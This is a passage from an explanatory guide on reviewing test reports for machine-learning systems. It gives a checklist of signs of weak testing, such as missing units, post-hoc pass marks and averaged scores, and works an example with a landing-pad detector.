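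Aviation is handled separately. In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness for comment. They are meant to add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation rules.

### A checklist for reviewing a test report

A reviewer who has only the report can still spot many defects, because each leaves a recognisable sign.

| Sign in the report | Likely defect | What to ask for |
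|---|---|---|
| No failures at all | The tests were too easy or too few | Larger deviations until the model fails, and the upper limit on the failure rate |
| Deviations without units, such as "severity 3" | Nobody can compare the tests with conditions in use | Physical values, with the nominal value beside them |
| One average score | A weakness in one condition may be hidden | Results and numbers of tests for each condition |
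| No date for the domain description | The tests may belong to an earlier domain | Dates and versions of the description and the model |
| Pass marks that first appear beside the results | The tester may have chosen them afterwards | The dated test plan |
| The same test set before and after retraining | Outside tests have become inside tests | Fresh tests inside the new domain and beyond it |
| Thousands of images but no number of flights or patients | Related cases counted as independent | The number of independent sources |
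| A monitor's detection rate without its false alarm rate or a tested fallback | The monitor may be unusable or ineffective | Results from complete runs, including the fallback |

The date matters because Waymo's August statement includes freeways, and a reviewer who relied on it after 11 November would have had the wrong domain for California.

Suppose a report on the landing-pad detector contains only this result: "In 2,000 tests at severities 1 to 5, accuracy was 94%, with no critical failures." The detector failed 120 tests. If 100 of the tests took place at dusk, it could have failed every one of them. The reviewer also can't tell how dark severity 5 was, or whether the tester decided what counted as "critical" before seeing the failures.
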